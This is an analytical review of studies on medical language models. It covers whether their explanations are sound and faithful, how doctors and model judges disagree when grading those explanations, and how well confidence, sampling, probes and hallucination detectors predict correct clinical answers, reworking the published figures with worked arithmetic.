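The study counts only the reasons for rejecting wrong options. A model may correctly explain why the patient has lung cancer and still give a wrong reason for ruling out fibrosis, so these percentages don't mean that the models chose the right option for a bad reason. The study also gives no matching figure for wrong answers. Its results therefore show that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasons, but not how much more likely sound reasons are when the answer is right.

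The judge made mistakes too. In a question about diabetic kidney disease, one wrong option stated that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely. Gemma rejected it for the same reason as the physician, that heavy protein loss is likely, but the judge labeled Gemma's reason wrong. It did the same to three of the four models. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues acknowledge that such errors inflate the figures for every model and that no physician checked the judge's labels.

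If the judge wrongly rejected even 5% of sound reasons, 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of answers with three sound reasons would appear to have a bad one, which is about Gemma's whole rate. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemma is harder to dismiss, because the same judge graded both and the gap remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Abstaining on the exam

On the MIR exam, a right answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one point and a blank scores zero. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold set at 25%, so answering raises a candidate's expected score when the chance of being right is above that.

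The researchers compared three policies. The first answers every question. The second abstains when the chance of being right is below 25%. To estimate that chance, the researchers sorted the model's answers on the other seven exams into ten groups by confidence and used each group's accuracy. They couldn't use the model's confidence directly, because the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is never below 25%. The third policy, the oracle, uses the answer key to give only the right answers. The table shows net scores per 100 questions, which are the number of right answers minus a third of the number of wrong ones.

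| Model | Answer everything | Abstain below 25% | Oracle | Accuracy on the least confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.7 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.6 | 44.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.7 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 62.1 | 30.3% |

The second policy left no blanks on any of the eight exams for any model. The models' confidence helped predict which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3-8B and 0.80 for the others, but even their least confident answers were right more than a quarter of the time. Skipping the least confident tenth of answers on each exam would have lowered the score in 28 of 32 cases.

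The oracle uses the same model as the second policy and gains its extra points entirely by leaving wrong answers blank. A better correctness predictor could therefore recover some of those points, if it could pick out a group of answers that are right less than 25% of the time. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, however, describe them as points that only a more accurate model could recover.

Predictors like this would not improve the remaining explanations. The oracle checks only whether the chosen option is right, so it would keep every right answer that came with a bad explanation.

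### When diagnosis and reasoning scores move together

A study of hospital patients seems to show the opposite. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the records and scans of patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. For 300 of these cases, pairs of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis and written down their reasoning. A jury of three language models then scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning from 1 to 5.

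Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Ten models and 300 cases make at most 3,000 pairs, so the reported total may include repeated runs. The researchers conclude that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but a model that recognized a familiar pattern and then wrote the textbook account of the disease would also score well on both.

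The same jury gave both scores, and the scoring rules link them. The reasoning score measures how closely a model's account matches the specialists' account, including the findings they relied on, so a model that diagnoses a different disease can hardly match it. The researchers state elsewhere in the paper that the jury didn't have access to the specialists' reasoning. If so, the jury could judge the model's reasoning only against the reference diagnosis, which would link the scores even more closely.

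Mistakes in the reference would also lower both scores at once. More senior doctors reviewed 20 of the cases on which the models and the specialists disagreed most. When the jury used these doctors' diagnoses as the reference, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists.

The jury's scores had a correlation with the specialists' scores of 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for reasoning. Both figures are lower than the correlation between the jury's own two scores, as one would expect if the jury marked reasoning down after deciding that a diagnosis was wrong.

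Human graders have found a weaker link. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the outputs of GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, on rare cases. The accuracy of the diagnosis correlated at 0.69 with the depth of its justification. GPT-4o-mini's justification score never fell below 0.5 out of 1, even when its diagnosis was wrong. The same people gave both scores here too, so part of the correlation may come from the graders.

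A right diagnosis may also make human graders lenient. In one of the Johannesburg cases, the specialists diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, because the brain scan showed no bleeding. The model reached the same diagnosis but wrote only that the scan "would help rule out" bleeding, without reporting the result. The specialists gave the model's reasoning 5 out of 5.

The link between correct diagnoses and good reasoning is probably partly real, because these models had to name a disease without a list of options and were unlikely to name a rare one by luck. A proper test of the link would have one group of graders score the diagnoses and another score the reasoning with the diagnosis hidden. Even a strong link would be compatible with the Spanish results, since an explanation can get a high overall score despite one false reason.

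### Removing a cited concept

The concept-removal test from the first section checks whether an explanation is faithful, not whether it is true. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the original answer was right and 39.8% of the time when it was wrong. The gap appeared in all six models.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
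| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 35% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 30% | 52% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 41% |
| MedGemma-27B | 21% | 36% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 25% | 32% |

The researchers suggest that models reach many of their right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible medical language. If so, a right answer is a sign of a less faithful explanation. But the same pattern could arise if right answers mostly come from easy questions, where several clues each point to the answer. On such a question, a model could cite two clues and use both.

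| | Either clue is enough | Both clues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| First clue removed | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
| Second clue removed | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
| Share of cited clues that pass the test | 0% | 100% |

The explanation is equally faithful in both columns. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would also make that diagnosis without the cough.

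Difficulty alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones come from easy questions. Suppose also that removing a concept changes the answer 15% of the time on easy questions and 46% of the time on the rest, whether or not the answer was right. The expected rates are then:

- right answers: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.212
- wrong answers: 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.398

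These match the published figures, even though correctness itself makes no difference in the example. The 80–20 split is invented, but it fits the 102 of 150 questions that the researchers classed as easy. Their results also vary with difficulty, as they should if this account is right. For MiniMax, removing a concept changed the answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

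Random variation may add to the gap. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, about 12% of the answers differed from the model's most common one. If the removal runs used the same random sampling, some answers changed by chance and not because a concept was missing. Wrong answers tend to be less stable, so chance would raise their rate of change more than that of right answers. The more consistently the models answered a question, the less often their answers changed after a removal (a correlation of −0.47), which fits this explanation.

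None of this means that the explanations were faithful. Removing one concept would often leave the answer unchanged whether the model was using redundant clues or a shortcut. Removing the cited concepts together would help to distinguish these cases. If the answer changes only when the last cited clue is gone, the model was probably using those clues. If the answer stays the same even then, something else was enough to produce it. Bolla and colleagues list removing several concepts at once as future work.

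The image was redundant for 58% of the Spanish exam questions that came with one, because the text was enough. Gemma answered these questions correctly in all three conditions tested: with the right image, with no image and with an image from a different question.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, which they interpret as agreement without shared reasoning. But repeated runs of a single model shared only about 3% to 13% of their concepts, so the measure probably counts different wordings of the same concept as different concepts.

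### Changing the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed, rather than removed, details in questions from four medical benchmarks. They swapped the patient's age or sex, negated a phrase such as "reports fever" or reversed a word such as "acute", then recorded whether each of 14 models changed its answer. For the 11 open models, they also checked whether the explanation mentioned the new detail. They couldn't do this for the three commercial models because they had not saved those explanations. The table covers 10,615 edits.

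| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Explanation doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. After the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model gave the same answer and still explained how to treat acute mountain sickness.

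The 72.9% figure sounds worse than it is. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. So the models were usually justified in keeping their answers, but it is unclear whether a good explanation would have mentioned the edit. Judging from the published rates, roughly 60% of the edits changed only the patient's age or sex, which many sound explanations would have no reason to discuss. It would help to know how often the explanations for the original questions mentioned the details that were later edited.

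The figure was similar, at 74.3%, when a language model judged whether the reasoning used the new detail, instead of a text search checking for the new word.

The 16.6% is more troubling. The researchers turned off random sampling, so an answer could change only because the text had changed. About 85% of the changed answers came with an explanation that didn't mention the new detail, and the share is the same without the two models that changed their answers most. These explanations left out something that had affected the answer, which is better evidence of unfaithfulness than an unchanged answer. The table combines right and wrong answers, though, so it can't show whether explanations of right answers are more faithful.

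Two further tests suggest that these models didn't need their written reasoning. In the first, the researchers shortened, deleted, reordered or altered steps of the reasoning and had the model continue. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. This test is rather weak, because the models could still see the question and solve it again. In the second, writing out the reasoning didn't generally improve the accuracy of the nine open models without special reasoning training, and the median difference was −0.4 points. These results may not apply to current leading models, which rely much more on extended reasoning.

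Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the answer doesn't depend on it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what produced the answer. A decorative explanation can still be true, and a student could learn from it.

### Disagreement about what is wrong

All of these studies depend on someone judging whether an explanation is sound, and doctors often disagree about this. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain why patients' complaints fitted their diagnoses, and three experienced doctors checked the explanations for errors of any kind. In the 388 cases where all three accepted the diagnosis, one doctor flagged 77 explanations, another flagged 26 and the third flagged 35.

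| Doctors who flagged the explanation | Explanations |
|---|---|
| None | 273 |
| One | 95 |
| Two | 17 |
| All three | 3 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published totals. At least two doctors flagged 20 explanations (5%), while at least one doctor flagged 115 (30%). If each doctor had flagged as many explanations as they actually did, but at random, at least two would have agreed on 13 or 14, only a little below the actual 20.

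A majority vote wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers found that a doctor who flagged an explanation alone had often noticed a real error that the other two had missed. Doctors who agreed that an explanation was flawed could still miss errors in it. One of the researchers, who had medical training, re-examined 40 explanations that at least two doctors had flagged and counted 24 with symptoms the patient hadn't reported. The doctors had identified 12 in their comments.

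More than a month later, the doctors judged new explanations that GPT-3.5 had written for 131 of the same complaints and diagnoses. Their verdicts on whether the explanation contained errors matched their earlier ones 72%, 82% and 92% of the time. Given how rarely each doctor flagged errors, chance alone would produce matches about 66%, 86% and 90% of the time. Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct, because the explanations were different.

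The explanations also made the doctors more likely to accept a diagnosis. One doctor accepted 38 diagnoses only when they came with an explanation and 11 only when they came without one, and the other two doctors showed the same tendency. Readers persuaded by an explanation may look less hard for its mistakes.

Later studies found similar disagreement. The two clinicians who worked with Xu and colleagues also reviewed 75 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer. One considered 17% of the changes harmful and the other 33%, and they agreed on only 13%. In the Johannesburg study, a second panel of specialists rescored 30 of the outputs, and its reasoning scores correlated only weakly with the first panel's (0.31).

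The graders in *CLExEval* agreed much better, with a reliability of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They had trained together on a shared scoring guide. The 0.80 covers all seven of their scores, including whether the diagnosis was right, which is easier to agree on than the quality of an explanation. The outputs also varied widely in quality because the researchers had removed important clues from many of the cases, and agreement tends to look higher when some outputs are obviously bad.

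Ajmal and colleagues then tested whether language models could replace the human graders. They collected 142 failures, cases in which the human score was 0.25 or lower, and had four models grade them. Each model received the full case, the scoring guide and the true diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as approval.

| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
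| DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled version) | 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in reasoning about alternative diagnoses. This makes sense because it could compare each diagnosis with the true one but had nothing similar to check the reasoning about alternatives against. The judge in the Spanish study also assessed reasons for rejecting alternatives, but it could compare them with a physician's comments. Similarly, the judge in the prosthodontics study could use a reference explanation.

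The test included only failures, so it doesn't show how the judges would have scored good explanations. HuatuoGPT approved everything, which makes it no more informative than the always-correct baseline. All four judges are small or old, and Claude Fable 5 was much better at finding errors in the physics solutions.

A more detailed scoring guide might improve agreement. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) separates an explanation's factual accuracy from whether each step follows and whether anything essential is missing. A right answer with invalid reasoning should get a low reasoning score. The rubric doesn't require strict logical proof, since clinical reasoning often deals in probabilities. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo warn that a high score isn't evidence of how the model reached its answer, and they haven't yet tested whether two graders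 using the rubric would agree.

Disagreement among graders becomes a bigger problem as models improve. García-Hidalgo and colleagues' judge found false statements in 0.8% of GPT-5.2's explanations for right answers on the Spanish exams, compared with 13% to 38% for the four open models. Some of that difference is probably real, since GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, but the two judges also looked for different things. If the true rate for strong models is 1% or 2%, graders who can't agree whether 5% or 30% of explanations are faulty won't be able to measure it.

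## How well correctness predictors work in clinical question answering

Someone who gets a medical answer from a language model has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose that acting on a right answer brings a benefit b, acting on a wrong one does harm h, and ignoring the answer does neither. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth pb − (1 − p)h on average. This is positive only when

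p > h/(h + b)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (h = 9b), acting on an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 90%. This threshold is 50% when harm and benefit are equal, and 99% when the harm is 99 times the benefit. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic to set their proposed penalty for wrong exam answers.

Applying the rule requires both calibration and good ranking. Suppose a predictor gives 100 answers a score of 95%, but only 80 of them are right. The rule accepts them all, which gives 80b − 20 × 9b = −100b. These could still be the 100 most reliable answers the model gave, so even a perfect ranking doesn't determine how many answers to accept. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a calibrated predictor could give every answer the same score of 89%, and the rule would then reject them all.

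The threshold applies to each answer, not to the average. Suppose a predictor accepts 80 answers that each have a 97% chance of being right and 20 that each have a 70% chance. The average chance is 91.6%, and acting on all 100 answers is worth 16b. Acting on only the first 80 is worth 56b, because acting on the other 20 loses 40b.

In the 2022 study that introduced Med-PaLM, an early medical language model, Google researchers sampled many answers to each MedQA question from the model that Med-PaLM was built on. They withheld the most common answer when too few samples agreed with it. Accuracy was 67.6% on all the questions, and 82.5% on the remaining answers when they withheld 45%. About half of the withheld answers were therefore right. Acting on the remaining answers would do more good than harm only if a wrong answer did less than 4.7 times as much harm as a right one did good.

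### Stated confidence and token probability

The easiest score to get is the confidence a model states. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties, each worded three ways. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, divided 100% among the four options. On average, the models gave their chosen option 76.1% when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. Llama-3-70B had the largest gap, at 5.9 points, and four models were more confident when wrong.

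GPT-4o's gap was 5.4 points, which would give an AUROC of about 0.60 if its scores were normally distributed with the published spreads. Weaker models also tended to state higher confidence than stronger ones, so a user who compared models by stated confidence would often trust the worse one.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) compared how well a model's stated confidence and the token probability of its answer letter predict whether the answer is correct. Nine models answered 2,522 MedQA questions, giving only a letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Token probability was the better predictor for every model, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC for both signals.

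The next table applies the rule with h = 9b to GPT-4o, which got 89% of the questions right. The counts are per 100 questions and come from the published rates at each signal's best cut-off.

| Answers used | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 11.0 | 89% | −10b |
| Stated confidence above the cut-off | 58.7 | 2.9 | 95% | +33b |
| Token probability above the cut-off | 70.3 | 1.4 | 98% | +57b |

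Using every answer does more harm than good, but using either signal to decide which answers to withhold produces a net benefit. However, filtering with the better signal removes about 19 right answers along with nearly ten wrong ones. The estimated benefits are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same answers they used to measure performance.

The token probabilities also show why calibration matters. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 99% was rejected, and only 66% of the rejected answers were right. A doctor who accepted every answer above 90% would have accepted some of these. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09, hardly better than the 0.098 from giving every answer an 89% chance of being right, even though its AUROC was 0.87. The probabilities are useful for ranking answers, but someone first has to grade a batch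 to find out how often answers with a given probability are right.

A model's stated confidence depends on how one asks for it. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 63% when Omar and colleagues had it divide 100% among four options. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single rating, the median for each of the nine models was at least 90. The two studies also used different exams, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

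These models are all old now. GPT-5.2's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on the Spanish exams described earlier, about the same as GPT-4o's token probability here. Bentegeac and colleagues note that token probability may be less useful for models that reason before answering. They also found that it predicted correctness poorly for small models on exam questions from mainland China, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B.

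### Repeated sampling across specialties

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested whether uncertainty signals work equally well throughout medicine. They used 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. Six specialties were common, such as cardiology and pediatrics, and had 145 questions each. The other five, including clinical psychology and speech-language pathology, appear less often in benchmarks. They used a language model to sort the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and procedure.

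Testoni and Calixto had ten open models answer each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. The entropy of the chosen options gave the best results overall, ahead of token probabilities and of confidence that the models stated in a second step. An earlier study that they build on also found that agreement among samples was the best signal for diagnosis and treatment questions, though its calibration was imperfect.

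The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had one of the highest AUROCs for separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. In a run with more random sampling, it answered only 42% of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.868. The reasoning model s1.1-32B answered 84% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.852. A weak model guesses often, and its guesses vary from run to run, so sampling detects them easily.

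This does not make the small model safer. Suppose a cut-off keeps 79% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones for both models, as a token-probability cut-off did for GPT-4o.

| Model | Right answers kept (per 100 questions) | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers | Net value with h = 9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.3 | 7.5 | 82% | −34b |
| s1.1-32B | 66.1 | 2.1 | 97% | +47b |

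The ranking is equally good in both rows, but the small model gives so many wrong answers that too many are still accepted. Someone who chooses a model by AUROC alone could therefore pick the wrong one.

Results also varied between specialties. With the same sampling method, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.50 in speech-language pathology. Some of this variation is probably noise. GPT-4.1 got about 90% of the gastroenterology questions right and only about 15 wrong, so the AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.06 or 0.07. The clinical psychology AUROC is based on only six or seven wrong answers.

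The result for speech-language pathology may reflect faulty questions or a faulty answer key. All 13 models, including the three from OpenAI, scored between 27% and 35%, when guessing would give 25%. Yet GPT-4.1 scored at least 88% in nearly every other specialty. Models of such different strength seem unlikely to all lack the same knowledge. If the key is wrong, the AUROC of 0.50 is weak evidence about the predictor.

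The calibration figures for the OpenAI models also look wrong. For GPT-4.1 in speech-language pathology, the reported average of ECE and the Brier score is 0.016, so the Brier score could be at most 0.032. With 31% of answers right, a Brier score that low would require scores that separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly, which is incompatible with the reported AUROC of 0.50.

Questions about procedures were the hardest for most of the stronger models. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training, had the highest accuracy on them, at 71.5%, but its uncertainty scores were the least reliable of the models compared. A hospital that chose it for that accuracy would have particular trouble telling which of its answers to trust.

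Sampling ten answers takes time, so Testoni and Calixto looked for signs of doubt in a single piece of reasoning. They counted its tokens, questions and uses of "Wait", then fitted a simple formula to graded answers. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the AUROC was 0.793, compared with 0.837 for sampling. For s1.1-32B, it was 0.769, compared with 0.861 for sampling and 0.773 for the probability of the whole answer. Longer reasoning lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer for both models. More uses of "Wait" lowered it for DeepSeek but raised it for s1.1, so the formula has to be fitted to each model.

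They also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of a score. The model answers each question 20 times, and the set contains every option that reaches a minimum share of those answers. The researchers chose this minimum using separate graded questions, so that the set should contain the right option 90% of the time.

| Model | Sets containing the right option | Average number of options |
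|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

The 90% target is an average over all questions, so meeting it does not mean that every group of questions meets the 90% threshold above. If the sets contained the right option for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, the average would be 90%, but acting on the hard ones would still lose more than it gained. Llama-3.1-70B did not reach even the 90% average, although its sampling scores were among the better calibrated ones.

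### Deferring on a small local model

A clinic that can't send patient data to an outside company may have to run a small model on its own computer. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, use probes on such a model's hidden states to decide how long it should work on a question and when it should pass the question to a person. The main version runs Qwen 3.5 4B, which can either answer quickly or reason at length first. On MedQA, a quick answer takes 9.8 seconds on average and is right 78.8% of the time. A long one takes 81 seconds and is right 86.2% of the time. The system works in four steps:

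1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and estimates whether a quick answer would be right. If the estimate is too low, the system skips to step 3.
2. The model writes a quick answer. A second probe reads the hidden state at the end of the answer and estimates whether it is right. If the estimate is high enough, the system goes to step 4.
3. The model reasons at length and writes a new answer, which the second probe also scores.
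4. The system delivers the answer if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise defers to a person.

To train it, the researchers had the model answer 10,178 MedQA questions in both ways and graded the results. They then fine-tuned the model so that its hidden states would carry more information about correctness, fitted the probes and calibrated them on another 1,272 questions. The test used a further 1,273. The table gives the AUROCs on MedQA for this model and two others.

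| Model | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Cogito v1 8B | 0.61 | 0.73 |

A classifier given only the text of the question scored about 0.54 for Qwen, so the difficulty of a MedQA question is hard to judge from its wording. Using the hidden state before the answer improves the prediction slightly, but not enough to be useful here. The best settings never skipped a quick answer, so the first probe had no effect on the results for this model. Fine-tuning raised the second probe's AUROC from 0.716 to 0.840 on quick answers, but only from 0.812 to 0.818 on long ones.

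The system reasoned at length on 29% of the questions. It answered 85.7% of all questions correctly and took 33 seconds on average, so it kept most of the benefit of long reasoning in less than half the time. These times were measured on a data-center graphics card, and a laptop or phone would take longer.

Deferral helped less. The system deferred 8.7% of the questions, which cut wrong answers from 14.3% of all questions to 9.7%, so about half of the deferred answers were wrong. Of the delivered answers, 89.4% were right. With h = 9b, deferral would reduce the net loss from acting on the delivered answers from 43b to 6b per 100 questions. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the system deferred 23.7% of the questions, and 77% of the delivered answers were right.

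The main reason is that the threshold was low. Alkiek and colleagues count a delivered wrong answer as a cost of 1 and a deferral as a cost of μ. Compared with using a right answer, a wrong one costs h + b and a deferral costs b, so

μ = b/(h + b)

which is 0.1 when h = 9b. The system should then deliver an answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. In the tests, the researchers used the same threshold for deferring as for deciding whether to reason further, and considered only values from 0.3 to 0.7. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would always get through. A clinic could raise the threshold, at the price of more deferrals.

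The same issue affects the server version, which chooses among four sizes of Qwen. Here the first probe did help, mainly by skipping the smallest model, which got only 46% of the MedQA questions right. The system was right on 81.8% of questions and took 11.6 seconds, while the largest model alone was right on 88.4% and took 29.9 seconds. The system therefore saves about three seconds for each percentage point of accuracy it loses, a trade few doctors would accept for a question about treatment. At its chosen settings, the server version also deferred no MedQA questions.

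The probes were trained and tested on the same exam. Earlier results showed that probes can predict less well when the subject changes, so a clinic would have to collect its own graded questions to know whether the scores still held.

### CHECK and its four tests

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) presents CHECK, a system that detects medical hallucinations with reported AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.96. In the first of its two parts, a language model judges separately whether a database of clinical trials supports an answer and whether the database contradicts it. An answer counts as a hallucination if the database contradicts it and doesn't support it.

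The second part needs no database. It runs the text of an answer through five other language models and records the probabilities they give to each token. It also measures how much the models disagree, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

If one model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. It would be 0 if both models gave the same probabilities. A classifier trained on labeled answers turns these measurements into a probability of hallucination. When the two parts of the system disagree, or the database doesn't cover the answer, the system sends the answer to a human expert.

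In the paper's best-known result, Llama-3.3-70B answered 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. The judge labeled 31% of the answers as hallucinations when the model was given only the trial's title, and 0.3% when it was given a summary of the trial. But the judge checked the answers against the same database of summaries, so in the second case the model had the reference text. The result shows that a model makes fewer mistakes when it can read the source. The comparison did not use the classifier to detect hallucinations.

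The high AUROCs come from the classifier, but "hallucination" means something different in each test.

| Test | What counted as a hallucination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | An answer that the database contradicted, according to a Llama judge | AUROC 0.95 |
| Disorders | A paragraph that GPT-4o had rewritten to make it false | AUROC 0.96 |
| MedQA | A wrong answer option | AUROC 0.95 |
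| HealthBench conversations | A reply that GPT-4o had rewritten to make it false | 98.4% accuracy |

Only the first test uses a model's own mistakes. The researchers split the answers at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so answers about the same trial could appear in both groups. They also took most of the true answers from runs with the summary and most of the false ones from runs with only the title. The classifier could therefore do well partly by recognizing which kind of run an answer came from. It caught 66% of the 82 hallucinations in the test set and was 91% accurate, compared with 82% for accepting every answer.

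In the two tests with rewritten text, GPT-4o was told to add errors that a medical professional would recognize. Such errors may be easier to find than those a model makes by itself. On the HealthBench conversations, simply asking GPT-4o five times whether a reply contained a hallucination gave 96.2% accuracy. The researchers also treated GPT-4o's original replies as true, although GPT-4o makes mistakes without being told to.

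The MedQA figure is the easiest to misread. The classifier had to separate 1,273 right options from 3,819 wrong ones, most of which no model would have chosen. A simple example shows how much this helps. Suppose that a model is right on 79% of questions and always gives 97% to its chosen option and 1% to each of the others. Its confidence is the same for every answer, so the AUROC for predicting whether its answers are right is 0.5. But 79% of the right options have the high score, compared with only 7% of the wrong ones. The AUROC for separating right options from wrong ones is

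0.79 × 0.93 + ½(0.79 × 0.07 + 0.21 × 0.93) = 0.86

A figure of 0.95 for options can't be compared with the 0.83 that Alkiek and colleagues found for a model's own answers.

When GPT-4o's answers to the MedQA questions were ranked by the classifier's hallucination score, more than 96% of the lowest-scoring 30% were correct. Accuracy was between 86% and 96% in the next 30% and between 70% and 87% in the remaining 40%. A user who requires 90% accuracy could safely accept the first group and perhaps part of the second, but would have to check the rest.

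Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues then had GPT-4o reason 12 times about each of the riskiest 40% of questions and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%, or about 15 more correct answers. They did not try 12 attempts on a random 40% or on every question, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. They also seem to have chosen the 40% cut-off by looking at the test results.

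Improvements at this level are hard to measure on MedQA. The paper cites an analysis by clinicians, which found that about 4% of the questions lack necessary information and another 3% may have the wrong answer in the key.

### What exam questions leave out

In the tests by Alkiek and colleagues, MedQA questions averaged 225 tokens, and most contained all the information needed to choose an answer. Real questions are usually shorter and vaguer. *MEDHALU*, by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, contains 2,077 health questions, including 690 from members of the public about medication, which averaged seven words.

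In one example, an airport worker who meets hundreds of people a day asks when it is safe to return to work without exposing anyone to shingles. The answer depends on whether the blisters have crusted over, which the question doesn't mention. A model might give the same advice in all ten runs because each run starts from the same incomplete description, yet that advice could still be wrong for this person. The best reply may be to ask about the blisters. Multiple-choice exams don't offer that option, so a predictor trained on exam answers hasn't learned to score it.

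Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether people and models could spot false answers to these questions. GPT-3.5 had written most of the answers with deliberate errors. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for answers with and without errors.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Laypeople | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (written by medical experts) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| MedicationQA (from the public) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
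| LiveQA (from the public, longer) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Experts did best on questions that other experts had written and much worse on long questions from the public. So grading answers to real questions may be hard even for the experts who would have to supply the labels. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores aren't a reliable guide to current models.

Real replies contain many claims. If a reply makes eight claims and each independently has a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.97⁸ = 78%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would need a 98.7% chance of being true. A score for the whole reply doesn't show which claim to check, but scoring claims one at a time is harder. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues applied their classifier to single claims instead of paragraphs, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.90 on clinical trials and from 0.96 to 0.76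 on disorders.

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) give some evidence that longer answers contain more errors. They had Llama-70B write questions and answers from textbook passages, and medically trained annotators checked the results. The annotators left 107 comments or disputes on 897 true-or-false questions, compared with 367 on 855 questions that asked for a list. Overall, 19.7% of the answers contained hallucinations, even though the model was given the passage. The definition of hallucination is broad, including irrelevant content and failures to follow instructions, and the model is old, so the 19.7% figure is not an estimate of how often current models give wrong clinical advice.

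In a second experiment, clinicians ranked answers from eight models and rated each answer as good, okay or bad. They agreed moderately on the ratings (kappa of 0.57 to 0.61) but hardly at all on the ranking (correlation of 0.06 to 0.18). People who judge open-ended advice may disagree about which answer is best, so a predictor may lack the fixed target it has on an exam, where one option is right.

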